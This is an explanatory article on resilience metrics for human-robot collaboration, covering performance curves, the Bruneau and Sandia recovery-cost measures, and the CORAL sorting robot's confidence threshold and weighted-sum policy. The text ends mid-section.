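# When a Disrupted Robot Should Slow Down, Pause or Hand Control to People: Weighing Recovery Time against Cost

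## What counts as a disruption and a recovery when people and robots share work?

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working or recover after something goes wrong. Researchers have applied it to power grids, hospitals, aviation and, more recently, robots that share a workspace with people. After a fault, such a robot can slow down, pause or pass the job to a person, as well as run normally or shut down, and the costs of these options differ.

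Suppose a robot arm sorts parts from a conveyor belt while a worker stands beside it. A camera above the belt photographs each part, software classifies it by colour, and the arm drops it into the matching box. Then the lamp over the camera fails. The images darken, red and brown parts become hard to tell apart, and the belt keeps bringing more of both. The arm can keep sorting slowly, stop, or signal the worker to sort by hand.

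The scene is close to the set-up of CORAL, a real robot arm described in *CAIS-DMA* (2023), a paper on decision software for collaborating robots. CORAL's set-up also tracks the worker's body so that the worker's movements can label the parts. Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated darkness as a disturbance for the same robot.

### From a failed lamp to a performance curve

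The software that classifies the parts and picks the arm's next move is a learned controller, meaning it chooses actions using a model fitted to data instead of hand-written rules. In Rimawi's robot, the model returns a probability for each class of object. If the highest probability reaches a fixed threshold, the arm acts alone. Otherwise, the robot prompts the person, and the person's answer becomes a new training example. Updating a model this way, one example at a time during operation, is called online learning.

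A disruption is an event that pushes a system's performance below its target. Engineers show this on a performance curve, which plots output over time before, during and after the event. Suppose the arm normally sorts twelve parts a minute. The curve stays flat at twelve, drops to perhaps five after the lamp fails, and climbs again once somebody replaces the lamp. Rimawi marks separate times on the curve for the event, the fall in performance, each recovery action and the return to an acceptable level. The event and the fall have separate times because a lamp can fail well before output drops. If performance never leaves the acceptable range, the lamp's failure doesn't count as a disruption in this sense.

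Whether a robot counts as disrupted or recovered depends on which measure is plotted. Rimawi plots autonomy, the share of recent items the robot handled without help, and treats the lowest value seen in normal operation as the acceptable minimum. By this measure, performance collapses during the ten-minute outage even if a worker correctly sorts every part by hand, although the same period would look acceptable if the measure were correctly sorted parts. The opposite case is more worrying, because a model that gives high probabilities to the wrong colours will score well on autonomy while the arm fills the wrong boxes. Rimawi warns that inaccurate autonomous actions waste work and lead to more human correction and retraining, but a claim that a robot "recovered" still needs to specify which measure went back up.

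Recovery also comes in degrees. Paglioni, Brown and Conrad (2026), in *Reliability to Resiliency*, adapt a scale from the modelling of repairs, on which a system can come back better than new, as good as new, the same as just before the failure, or worse than that. If nobody replaces the lamp, the model may also learn to sort dim images, so that performance returns to its old level although the lighting has not. But a model that learns the dark scene may get worse at handling the bright one, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Performance can then fall a second time when a technician replaces the lamp, which makes the repair itself a disruption.

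The robot can respond in three ways in the meantime. In degraded mode, it keeps working with less speed, force, scope or autonomy than normal. For example, the arm might move at a third of its usual speed, or sort only the colours that remain easy to distinguish. A pause is a stop from which the robot can resume, and a protective stop is a pause that a safety function triggers. A handover transfers a task, or a single decision, from the robot to a person. These responses overlap in practice. A robot that sorts the easy parts and passes the doubtful ones to the worker is both running in degraded mode and making handovers.

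### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions for a stated time. Paglioni and colleagues write it as R(t) = Pr(t_f > t), where t_f is the time of failure, so reliability at time t is the probability that the system fails later than t. A longer-lasting lamp raises reliability.

Robustness is the ability to withstand a disturbance with no change in performance. The arm is robust to the loss of the lamp if its model sorts as well in poor light as in good, so that the performance curve stays flat. Resilience applies when the curve dips. A resilient system absorbs part of the shock, recovers from the rest, and adapts where the old way of working no longer fits. Researchers use "resilience" more loosely than this. Woods (2015) sorted its technical uses into four groups, in one of which it is a synonym for robustness.

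The distinction matters because the three qualities can conflict. A system tuned tightly for normal conditions may be unable to adapt when conditions change. Paglioni and colleagues give the example of the Space Shuttle, where the pursuit of reliability left over 3,000 single points of failure and the programme could not adapt when problems emerged with the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. Protection against failure can also introduce new faults. A second lamp keeps the camera lit when the first one dies, but it adds wiring and a switch that can fail. Paglioni and colleagues argue that such conflicts come largely from treating the two qualities separately, and that organisations known for high reliability put effort into recovery as well as prevention.

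Evidence of resilience is hard to get because, as Paglioni and colleagues point out, resilience often becomes visible only once reliability has failed. A year of trouble-free sorting is good evidence that the lamp is reliable, but very little evidence of what the arm and the worker will do when it goes out.

### Two traditions with one name

Two research traditions study resilience, and they want different things from the concept.

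The safety-science tradition took shape at a symposium in 2004. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, trace it partly to dissatisfaction with models that describe accidents as a straight line from cause to harm. In the book that followed the symposium, *Resilience Engineering Concepts and Precepts*, Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson (2006) presented failure as a result of the adjustments that people and organisations must make to cope with a complex world, rather than as a breakdown. These adjustments usually work, but they are always approximate because time and resources are finite. Researchers in this tradition therefore focus much of their research on people at work, in emergency departments, space mission control and the teams that keep large websites running.

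The definition of resilience has widened since the 2006 book, which described an ability to "maintain or regain a dynamically stable state", according to Hollnagel's web page on the history of the term, *Resilience Engineering*. Later versions include sustaining operations under both expected and unexpected conditions, and using opportunities as well as surviving threats. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, treats resilience as something a system does and insists that the capacity for it must exist before a surprise occurs.

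Woods calls the opposite of resilience brittleness, a rapid collapse when events push a system past its limits. To anticipate such a collapse, Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, proposes tracking how much of a system's room for manoeuvre current events have used up. When none is left, the system is saturated. On the sorting line, this means paying attention to the worker rather than the lamp. If the worker is already feeding a second machine, there may be no spare capacity to absorb a handover, and a performance curve from an ordinary day would not reveal the shortage. This tradition aims to find such spare capacity, often in habits that managers cannot see from a distance, and to preserve it when there is pressure to cut it.

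Quantitative research on resilience in infrastructure and systems engineering starts from a curve of system performance over time. This research has its roots in ecology, where C. S. Holling wrote in 1973 about the capacity of ecosystems to absorb change and persist. Holling later distinguished "engineering resilience", the return to a single stable state after a shock, from "ecological resilience", which depends on how large a shock a system can take before it moves into a different state. Engineers have mostly assumed a single stable state and measured how long a system takes to return to it.

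*System Resilience*, an entry by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online handbook for systems engineers, defines resilience as the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity. Its measures include the duration of the failure, the duration of the recovery, the depth of the worst outage, and the ratio of performance regained to performance lost. Engineers can use such measures to write requirements into a contract, compare designs before building them, or choose between recovery actions while the line is idle. Rimawi's curve belongs to this tradition of measuring resilience, but in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) find no unified way to measure the return to performance.

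The shared name causes some confusion. Paglioni and colleagues describe resilience engineering as focused on faster recovery to a single equilibrium. According to Herrera and colleagues, Woods instead sees its contribution as the ability to stretch when surprises come and to keep adapting afterwards. The traditions agree that people are important. Brtis and colleagues list human participation among the techniques for achieving resilience because a person in the loop brings flexible thinking and action that the rest of the system lacks.

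### Who is in the workspace

The term "a person" is too vague for the sorting line because several people and at least two separate control systems could respond to the failed lamp, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Who or what | Can do after the lamp fails | Cannot normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who works beside the robot | Sort by hand, label parts for the model, press the stop button | Repair the camera or change the software |
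| Technician, who maintains it | Replace the lamp, recalibrate the camera, restore an earlier version of the model | Help before arriving |
| Remote supervisor, who watches several robots from elsewhere | Check images and status, approve a decision, send help | Touch a part, or see what the cameras miss |
| Robot, under its learned controller | Slow down, pause, signal a person | Override the stop system |
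| Safety-rated stop system | Halt the arm when a person comes too close or presses the button | Detect that a part is in the wrong box |

"Safety-rated" means that the manufacturer has shown that the system meets a set standard of dependability.

These distinctions are less clear in real workplaces. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023), in *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management*, studied a warehouse where mobile robots carry goods between human pickers. Supervisors sit on the same floor as the pickers and can redirect them by voice. When a robot loses its position or its network connection, it stops and shows a light. An operator then resets it without a technician by turning its reader towards a coded label on the nearest rack.

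One such reset gave the robot a false position because staff had rearranged the racks without changing the labels. The robot drove through a door left open for ventilation during the Covid-19 pandemic, and off some stairs. Its laser scanner, the second line of defence against collisions, did not prevent this because the doorway was clear and the scanner does not cover the area below the robot. Nobody was nearby. The pause had worked as intended, and so had the handover, in that an operator came and carried out the procedure. But people cannot read QR codes, so the operator could not tell that the label was wrong. Adriaensen and colleagues conclude that a label people could interpret would have given the operator a chance to catch the error. This is a single incident, but it shows that a recovery action can put a robot in more danger than the fault that prompted it.

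On a line like the one with the failed lamp, the stop system usually runs separately from the learned controller, with its own sensors, wiring and short, fixed program. This is mainly so that one fault does not disable both. If the sorting camera also guarded the worker, the failed lamp would remove that protection just as the arm became less predictable. A separate stop system is also easier to test. Under robot safety standards, manufacturers have to show that a stop will work when needed. Engineers can do this for a scanner and a relay because they can list the possible states of those parts, but they cannot list every image that a trained model will receive. Online learning makes testing harder still because the model keeps changing after it has passed.

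Separation also has a drawback, because the stop system has almost no information about the task. It cannot weigh a late delivery against a small risk or determine whether the operator has time to help. It only sets an outer limit, so when a disruption has not triggered a protective stop, a person or another system still has to choose between degraded mode, a pause and a handover.

That choice depends on lost output, human time, energy and the risk of harm. Degraded mode saves some output but keeps an arm moving near a person while its camera is unreliable. A pause stops most of that motion, but it also stops all sorting until the robot resumes. A handover can keep the parts flowing, but it takes the worker's time and attention away from other work. Idling, repeated work and retraining the model all use energy. Rimawi weighs recovery time against energy use and the number of human interventions,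 but does not include the risk of harm, leaving the interaction with safety to future research.

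## How is fast recovery weighed against what it costs?

Weighing lost output against a worker's time and the other costs of recovery requires a common scale. Researchers who work with performance curves built one in stages, measuring first the output lost, then the share of that loss a system recovers, and later the resources the recovery uses.

### Output lost and output regained

In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed measuring a community's resilience to earthquakes by the area between full performance and the performance curve. If Q(t) is performance at time t, as a percentage of normal, then

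loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

with the integral running from the disruption to the end of recovery. The integral adds up the shortfall at every instant, so it grows with both the depth and the length of the outage. In the simplest case, performance drops at once and climbs back in a straight line, and the area is a triangle. Suppose sorting falls to 40% of normal and recovers steadily over ten minutes. The loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-minutes. That equals three minutes of full output, or 36 parts on a line that normally sorts twelve a minute.

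A fall to 70% with a twenty-minute recovery also results in 36 lost parts, but the two outages may not be equally bad. A packing machine that shuts off when the flow drops below half would keep running during the shallow outage and stop during the deep one. In *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, a review of 273 publications, Poulin and Kane (2021) report that Bruneau and Andrei Reinhorn themselves later urged care with single measures, because dissimilar curves can give equal values. Measures based on area were still the most common kind in the review, and *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) also describes them as prevalent.

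Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2012), in *Generic metrics and quantitative approaches for system resilience*, took a different approach and made resilience a function of time. Their measure divides the performance regained so far by the performance lost:

recovery ratio at time t = (F(t) − F(t_d)) / (F(t₀) − F(t_d))

Here F is performance, t₀ is a moment before the disruption, and t_d is when the system has reached its disrupted state. The ratio is 0 when performance is at its lowest and 1 when it has returned to its old level.

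Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2010), in *A Generic Quantitative Approach to Resilience*, worked through four cases with an earlier version of the ratio. A system that falls from 100 to 80 and one that falls from 100 to 60 both score 100% if they return to 100. If both recover only to 90, the system that fell further gets the better score, 75% against 50%, although both end up at the same level. A system that never falls gets no score, because there is no loss to divide by. The ratio is more useful when the damage has already happened and is the same for every option, such as when engineers are choosing which of several broken components to repair first.

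Neither measure includes the cost of recovery. In the 2010 paper, Henry and Ramirez-Marquez applied their ratio to Cantor Fitzgerald, a trading firm with offices in the World Trade Center. The attack of 11 September 2001 killed every employee who was at work there. In less than two months the firm was handling its usual volume of bond trades and 80% of its usual stock trades, and it later recovered fully, which gives a score of 100%. That score is correct for trading volume, but it leaves out the deaths and the costs of recruiting new staff and of the duplicate computer systems in New Jersey and London that made the recovery possible.

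### Adding what the recovery consumes

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, proposed a measure with a separate term for the resources used. Warren, Vugrin and Ehlen, in *Overcoming Challenges in Critical Infrastructure Resilience Analysis*, define resilience to a given event as the ability to reduce efficiently both the size and the duration of the deviation from targeted performance. They calculate two quantities. Systemic impact is the output lost, and recovery effort is the total of the resources spent on recovering, such as labour, money or spare parts:

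systemic impact = ∫ (target(t) − actual(t)) dt

recovery effort = ∫ effort(t) dt

The resilience cost combines them:

resilience cost = (systemic impact + α × recovery effort) / ∫ target(t) dt

All three integrals run from the disruption to the end of recovery, and a lower cost means more resilience. Dividing by the targeted output lets an analyst compare a small cell with a large factory.

The weight α (alpha) sets how much a unit of recovery effort counts relative to a unit of lost output, so a larger α puts more emphasis on recovery effort. Warren and colleagues describe α = 1 as weighing the two equally, but this is only meaningful if both are measured in the same unit. If the analyst counts lost output in parts and effort in minutes of human work, α = 1 means that one minute of work counts as much as one lost part.

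The units match when lost production and recovery effort are both measured in dollars. In *A Resilience Assessment Framework for Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, Vugrin, Warren and Ehlen (2010) simulated the effect of two hurricanes on the US petrochemical industry, each of which shut the affected plants for 25 days. The Houston hurricane cost $3.6 billion in lost production, against a target of $20 billion, and $55 million in extra marketing and transport. The New Orleans hurricane cost $600 million in lost production and about $18 million in recovery. The resilience costs were 0.19 and 0.03, so the industry was more resilient to the New Orleans hurricane. In the Houston case, α would have to be about 65 for recovery effort to count as much as lost production. Recovery was so cheap that Bruneau's area would have led to the same conclusion. On a sorting line, where the main resource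 may be the only worker within reach, the recovery term can easily decide the result.

Sandia's framework defines two versions of the cost. The recovery-dependent cost is what a system incurs under one specified strategy, such as always handing the job to a worker. The optimal cost is the lowest that any available strategy could achieve. The difference between them is how much a better decision could save without new equipment. The optimal cost is harder to find because effort changes performance, which in turn changes how much further effort is worthwhile. Warren and colleagues see promise in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with such loops, but caution that its theoretical constraints, such as assuming that systems are linear, may limit its use.

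Warren and colleagues define the recovery target as an output that is reasonable and acceptable after the event. It may differ from the old level of performance, vary with the disruption and change over time. The owner of a wrecked plant may spend the insurance payment on a better one, or on a different one if the market has changed. The target can also be lower than the old level. Poulin and Kane note that three years after Hurricane Katrina some regions had only half as many electricity customers as before the storm, so the grid there would still look half broken if measured against the old number.

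The freedom to choose the performance target can be abused. Suppose a supervisor slows the conveyor belt to half speed while the lamp is out. A robot that sorts at half speed then shows no loss against the new target. The loss has really been avoided if the next station has a stock of sorted parts to draw on, and Poulin and Kane count adjusting the target among the ways to improve resilience. But if the next station is standing idle, the lower target only hides the loss. The analyst therefore has to settle the target, the boundaries of the system and the point at which recovery is complete before comparing responses.

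### Four supply systems

*The Role of Recovery Costs in Optimization of Infrastructure Resilience* (Vugrin and Camphouse, 2010) uses a simple simulation to show that the extra term can change a conclusion. In the simulation, a manager tries to keep a stock of goods at a planned level while meeting demand that varies over time. Between time 1 and time 1.2, a disruption lowers the arrival rate of new stock by one unit. The base system has one production site and no reserve. Of the other three systems, one adds an emergency reserve that can go directly to consumers, one adds three production sites that the disruption does not hit, and one adds both.

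Vugrin and Camphouse squared the quantities before integrating them so that they could find the best use of the reserve with a standard method from control theory. Systemic impact became ∫ (demand − consumption)² dt, and recovery effort became ∫ 0.01 × (emergency supply rate)² dt. A shortfall of two units therefore counts four times as much as a shortfall of one, unlike in Sandia's definition, which uses the plain area. Total targeted output was 95. The last column of the table shows the cost recalculated from the printed terms at α = 1.

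| System | Systemic impact | Recovery effort | Optimal cost as printed | Cost at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.4 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0147 |
| Four sites | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.00116 |
| Reserve | 0.023 | 0.0077 | 0.00025 | 0.000323 |
| Four sites and reserve | 0.023 | 0.0071 | 0.00024 | 0.000317 |

The two systems with a reserve lose the same amount of output, so by Bruneau's measure the additional sites bring no benefit once there is a reserve. Vugrin and Camphouse call this result counterintuitive. The system with four sites needs less recovery effort, however, because the disruption affects only a quarter of its stocks and the manager draws less on the reserve.

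At α = 1, the terms for the two systems with a reserve give costs of 0.000323 and 0.000317 instead of the printed 0.00025 and 0.00024, a difference too large to be explained by rounding. An α of about 0.1 or less would come close to the printed figures, but Vugrin and Camphouse do not state the value they used. Their second table, which applies Bruneau's measure to the same systems, appears to contain a misprint. It lists 0.0024 for both tied systems, but 0.023 divided by 95 is 0.00024. The larger number would also put them behind the system with four sites and no reserve, at 0.0013, yet the table ranks them joint first.

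None of this changes the ranking. If two systems lose the same output, the one that needs less effort ranks better for any α above zero. But the margin is only about 2% at α = 1, and the matching output losses are rounded to two digits, so a small difference in the missing digits could reverse the order.

A bigger concern is that the formula counts only resources spent after the disruption as effort. It leaves out the work of building the three additional sites and keeping them running all year. In a robot cell, it would likewise leave out the cost of a second lamp or a worker on permanent standby.

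The table also shows how the cost of a given strategy differs from the optimal cost. If the manager kept using the reserve exactly as in the last row while α rose above about 12, four sites with a reserve would appear worse than four sites without one, because each use of the reserve would count for more than the shortage it prevents. Adding a reserve cannot raise the optimal cost, because the manager can choose not to use it.

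### Twenty minutes in one cell

An invented example illustrates the role of α. A robot cell has a target of 6 parts a minute. Its lamp fails 20 minutes before the shift ends, leaving a target of 120 parts for the remaining time. In degraded mode, the robot sorts at half speed and loses 60 parts, and someone spends 2 minutes checking its work. A pause for repair stops the cell for 8 minutes and loses 48 parts, and the repair and restart take 10 minutes of a technician's time. In a handover, the operator, who is a little slower than the robot, sorts by hand for the full 20 minutes and loses 25 parts.

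| Response | Parts lost | Person-minutes | Cost at α = 1 | Cost at α = 2 | Cost at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded mode | 60 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Pause for repair | 48 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Handover | 25 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Degraded mode and handover cost the same when 60 + 2α = 25 + 20α, which gives α = 35/18, or about 1.94. The cell should hand over if a minute of someone's time is worth less than 1.94 parts, and run in degraded mode if it is worth more.

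Pausing is never the lowest-cost option, because it has a lower cost than degraded mode only when α is below 1.5 and a lower cost than handover only when α is above 2.3. But neither alternative is better than pausing on both time and parts lost, since degraded mode loses more parts and handover takes more time. A manager who has a technician free for ten minutes and nobody to sort by hand could sensibly prefer to pause.

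A chart with person-minutes along the bottom and parts lost up the side shows why. Better outcomes lie towards the bottom left. Degraded mode is at 2 minutes and 60 parts, pausing is at 10 minutes and 48 parts, and handover is at 20 minutes and 25 parts. A straight line from degraded mode to handover passes through about 44 parts at 10 minutes, so pausing lies just above the line.

On this chart, all combinations with the same total cost form a straight line sloping down to the right, and a higher α makes the slope steeper. The response with the lowest total cost is the first point such a line touches as it slides up from the bottom left corner. For any α, the line reaches degraded mode or handover before it reaches pausing, because a weighted sum can never select a point that lies behind the line joining two others. The same limit applies to the weighted sum used in CORAL.

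How much this matters depends on whether the cell can mix its responses. If losses and effort build up at a constant rate, the operator could sort by hand for about nine of the 20 minutes and leave the robot in degraded mode for the rest. This would take 10 person-minutes and lose about 44 parts, which is better than the pause. But the mixture needs the operator and the pause needs the technician, and only one of them may be available.

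Setting a limit can make pausing the best choice even when no weight can. If the manager allows at most 12 person-minutes and wants to lose the fewest parts within that allowance, handover is ruled out, and pausing is better than degraded mode because it loses 48 parts instead of 60. The manager can also set limits on harm or on the time spent waiting for a worker.

### Disruptions that nobody listed

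All the measures so far treat resilience as rebound, the first of four meanings that Woods distinguished in 2015. Woods and Hollnagel consider this too narrow. A rebound curve shows how one disruption affected one system, and in a simulation somebody must have thought of that disruption beforehand. It doesn't capture a system's ability to stretch when surprises come, which Woods calls graceful extensibility. A surprise here is an event that exposes a mistake in people's model of the system, not just a rare event with a known probability.

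Hollnagel's definition of resilience, quoted in *On the quantitative resilience assessment of complex engineered systems* (Yang, Sun and Geng, 2023), includes adjustments that a system makes before a disturbance. An operator makes such an adjustment by fetching a spare when the lamp starts to flicker. The performance curve then stays flat, so a rebound measure records no recovery. Yang and colleagues agree that a focus on rebound narrows people's thinking to specific disruptions and can leave a system brittle. But they left anticipation out of their own quantitative framework because they could not represent it with existing models based on performance curves. These concessions are fairly strong support for the objection because they come from researchers who want to measure resilience.

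In the cell at α = 1, handover clearly has the lowest cost, but it occupies the operator for the full 20 minutes. If the conveyor jams in the tenth minute, nobody is free to clear it. Degraded mode has a higher cost under the formula but leaves the operator free for 18 minutes. An analyst who minimises the cost of a dead lamp can therefore choose the response that leaves the least capacity to handle the next problem. Woods calls this kind of failure decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to respond while disturbances keep coming.

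Woods describes two other ways in which systems become brittle. Groups can work at cross-purposes, each pursuing its own goals at the expense of the whole. For example, the sorting cell might improve its own figures by borrowing an operator from the next cell, while the next cell's output falls. People can also keep using an approach after conditions have changed, for example by keeping a value of α from when the plant had twice as many staff.

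But graceful extensibility is hard to quantify. The evidence for it comes mainly from case studies, such as studies of emergency departments reorganising after a mass casualty event. Free operator minutes give at least a rough measure of the remaining room for manoeuvre that Woods wants to track, but there is no way to measure future demands that are true surprises.

Warren and colleagues at Sandia concede part of the objection. They say their framework supports statements of the form "System X is more resilient than System Y to disruption Z", but not the statement that a system is resilient. The measure is still good for choosing a response, because once the lamp is out, the disruption is known and the robot's three possible responses can be compared to find the one with the lowest cost. But testing a robot against a failed lamp does not justify a manufacturer in advertising it as resilient.

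Testing more disruptions helps, but the tests cover only disruptions that someone thought to list. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out that a set of curves for different events reveals more of a system's underlying capacity than a single curve, which shows the outcome of one event. An engineer could test the cell with a dead lamp, a jammed belt, and both at once. Poulin and Kane warn against averaging the resulting curves. Suppose one outage stops the cell completely for the first five minutes and another stops it for five minutes starting at minute ten. The average curve shows a total of ten minutes at half output. It gives the right average loss, but a duration and depth that match neither outage.

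### Who sets the weight and the time horizon?

The physics of the cell does not determine the weight α. Poulin and Kane found that researchers seldom justify or check their weights. One study in their review treats electricity as twice as important as water, another treats it as nine times as important, and a study of hospitals gives two measures equal weight for simplicity. Researchers also disagree about how much the choice matters. Cimellaro and colleagues concluded that weights made little difference to the recommendations for a gas network, whereas Thekdi and Santos found that the value of investments varied widely depending on which of five stakeholders' weights were used.

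One way to set α is to use prices. If a sorted part is worth 50 cents and a minute of labour costs 60 cents, α is 1.2, and the cell should hand over to the operator. But suppose the operator has to leave a second machine that makes three parts a minute of the same value. Each minute of sorting by hand then means three fewer parts from that machine, so α is at least 3, and degraded mode is cheapest. Because α depends on the operator's other work, which changes during the day, a value fixed at installation will often be wrong.

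Wages also leave out many secondary costs, meaning any costs of recovering other than lost output, such as fatigue, lost trust in the robot or new risks. The formula also treats every lost part as equally important. In *A Framework for the Resilience Analysis of Electric Infrastructure Systems*, Toroghi and Thomas avoid this problem for power cuts by separating users into priority, urgent and routine groups, so that a hospital's outage is not averaged with those of ordinary homes. A factory could similarly separate parts that a customer is waiting for from parts going into storage.

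Yang and colleagues recommend identifying the most important stakeholder, such as a port authority overseeing shipments of liquefied gas, and using that stakeholder's values to decide what to measure. On a factory floor, this would probably be the production manager, who sees the lost parts but does not do the extra sorting. An operator might reasonably set α higher. It would help to report the switching point as well as the recommendation, so that the manager and operator can usefully debate whether a minute of the operator's time is worth more than two parts.

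The time horizon can matter as much as α. Sandia's integrals run until recovery is complete, which makes it hard to compare responses that take different lengths of time. The pause lasts 8 minutes and loses all 48 parts targeted for that time. At α = 1, its cost is 1.21 when measured over those 8 minutes, but 0.48 over 20 minutes. Poulin and Kane therefore advise using an interval that does not depend on the curve. But if the interval is very long, the cost of any temporary outage shrinks towards zero because normal running fills most of the interval. Over an eight-hour shift, the pause's cost would be 0.02.

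The choice of horizon can also change which response has the lowest cost. Suppose that, without a pause, nobody repairs the lamp before the end of the shift, and that degraded mode and handover keep losing parts and using time at the same rates. If the lamp fails 22 minutes before the end instead of 20, pausing has the lowest cost for values of α between about 1.7 and 2.3. If it fails 40 minutes before the end, pausing loses fewer parts and uses less time than handover, and it has the lowest cost for any α below 12.

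## What happened when a collaborating robot was given this trade-off?

Rimawi built this kind of trade-off into CORAL during a doctorate at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in Italy, working from 2022 to 2025 with Antonio Liotta, Barbara Russo and Marco Todescato. Rimawi's software scores only the next action, not a whole recovery as Sandia's formula does. For each object that arrives during a disruption, the software compares having the robot sort it alone with asking the person to do it. The result can override the robot's normal choice.

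### The classifier and its threshold

CORAL sorts coloured objects into boxes marked red, green and blue. Software turns the camera's picture of each object into a colour histogram, which counts the pixels in each range of colour values. A linear classifier then multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the results for each box, and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to one.

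The model starts untrained. Each time a person labels an object by putting it in a box, the model shifts its weights slightly to fit that example.

The highest of the three probabilities is the robot's confidence, which has to reach a threshold K before the arm sorts an object alone. Rimawi sets K with a formula that depends on the number of classes n:

K = 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With three classes, K = 0.333 + 0.05, or about 0.38. The first term is what guessing would give, and the second is a margin that prevents near-ties between colours.

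This threshold is low. If the probabilities are accurate, an object the arm sorts at exactly the threshold has a 62% chance of going into the wrong box. With ten classes the formula gives 0.105, barely above the 0.1 expected from random guessing. Factory managers who cared about misplaced parts would probably want a much higher threshold and would have to accept more requests for help.

Rimawi and Todescato (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, chose a similar value, 0.40, by trial. At 0.33, two colours often had almost the same probability, and at 0.50 the robot took too long to train.

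### How the software tracks performance

Rimawi measures autonomy with the autonomous classification ratio (ACR), which in these experiments is the share of the last five objects for which the robot's confidence reached K. The software records a 1 if the confidence reaches K and a 0 if it does not. If the last five entries, from oldest to newest, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, the ACR is 0.6. If the robot's confidence is below K for the next object, a 0 replaces the oldest entry, a 1, and the ACR falls to 0.4.

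In Rimawi's printed algorithm, the entries depend on the classifier's confidence, not on what the arm then does. If the trade-off software makes the robot sort an object despite low confidence, the entry is still 0, so the robot can work alone most of the time while its ACR stays low.

The software uses the ACR to divide each experiment into states:

- **Steady state.** This begins when the ACR first reaches 1. The lowest ACR before the disruption becomes the minimum acceptable level.
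- **Disruptive state.** The ACR drops below 0.5 and then to 0, at which point the software starts choosing recovery actions.
- **Recovered state.** The ACR stays at or above the minimum for as long as the steady state lasted, which Rimawi set at 30 objects. This state falls within the disruptive state, because the lamp is still off.
- **Final state.** This begins when the experimenter switches the lamp back on.

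An ACR of 0 means the robot was unsure about five objects in a row. A milder disruption, in which it was unsure about every other object, would never start the recovery software. Rimawi acknowledges that the method missed some drops in performance but describes them as rare.

The threshold for recovery can also be low. In Rimawi and Todescato's experiment, the minimum ACR in the steady state was 0.40, so the robot could count as recovered while it was unsure about three of every five objects. The minimum is also specific to each run, so a robot that happens to do well before the lamp fails has to meet a higher standard afterwards, which makes runs harder to compare.

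### Two actions and a weighted sum

The software describes each action by its running time, its carbon dioxide emissions and the number of human interactions remaining from a fixed allowance. The emissions are those of the computer's processor while the model makes a prediction or learns from an answer. Rimawi measures the energy used and multiplies it by the average emissions of Italian electricity, about 331 grams per kilowatt-hour. The software predicts the next values for time and emissions by moving its old estimates halfway towards the latest measurements. Human interactions have a fixed allowance because managers want to limit how often the robot calls on the person.

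Rimawi calls the simplest of the three policies a one-agent policy. It is a weighted sum, and the robot takes the action with the higher score:

score = w_r × p × N(1/t) + w_g × (1 − p) × [N(h) + N(1/c)]

Here p is the classifier's confidence, t is the running time, c is the emissions, and h is the number of human interactions left after the action. The weight w_r applies to resilience, meaning speed, and w_g applies to what Rimawi calls greenness. N makes the values for the two actions comparable by dividing each by the square root of the sum of their squares.

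As an invented example, suppose that sorting alone takes 4 seconds and produces 2 units of emissions, while asking the person takes 8 seconds and produces 1 unit. The person has 20 interactions left, or 19 if the robot asks now.

| | Sort alone | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, t | 4 | 8 |
| Emissions, c | 2 | 1 |
| Interactions left, h | 20 | 19 |
| N(1/t) | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| N(1/c) | 0.447 | 0.894 |
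| N(h) | 0.725 | 0.689 |

With both weights at 0.5, as in Rimawi's experiments, the scores are:

sort alone = 0.5 × [0.894p + 1.172(1 − p)]

ask = 0.5 × [0.447p + 1.583(1 − p)]

They are equal when 0.447p = 0.411(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.48. The robot asks when its confidence is below 0.48 and sorts alone when it is above. So the weighted sum amounts to a new confidence threshold, which changes with the time, emissions and allowance.

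The threshold is sensitive to the weights. If speed counts twice as much as greenness, the threshold falls to 0.31. The highest of three probabilities that sum to one can't be less than 0.33, so the robot would never ask. With equal weights, the threshold also falls, to 0.28, when only three interactions are left in the allowance, so the robot stops asking before the allowance runs out.

When the robot's confidence is low, the formula only shifts weight from speed to greenness and, oddly, adds no expected penalty for putting an object in the wrong box. The robot then asks for help because asking has lower emissions in the example. If asking were slower and had higher emissions, the robot would sort alone even when it was guessing.

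The person's answer is also a training example that can make the next objects easier to classify, but the weighted sum leaves out this benefit because it counts only the time, emissions and human help for the current object. A robot that relies on the sum could therefore keep avoiding small amounts of these now and leave its model too poorly trained to recover.

In *GResilience*, Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier formula with separate weights for time, emissions and human labour, and planned to search for the weights that produced the highest score. That would have been a poor way to set the weights, because the score can rise just from putting more weight on whichever attribute already looks good. Fixing both weights at 0.5 avoids this, but Rimawi's only reason for choosing 0.5 is that the two goals should count equally.

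### The same choice as a game

Rimawi's two-agent policy treats speed and greenness as players in a game based on the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, and each would rather attend the other's choice together than their own alone. In CORAL's version, the resilience player prefers the faster action, usually sorting alone, and the greenness player prefers asking. Their payoffs are:

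resilience payoff = β × p × N(1/t)

greenness payoff = β × (1 − p) × N(1/h) × N(1/c)

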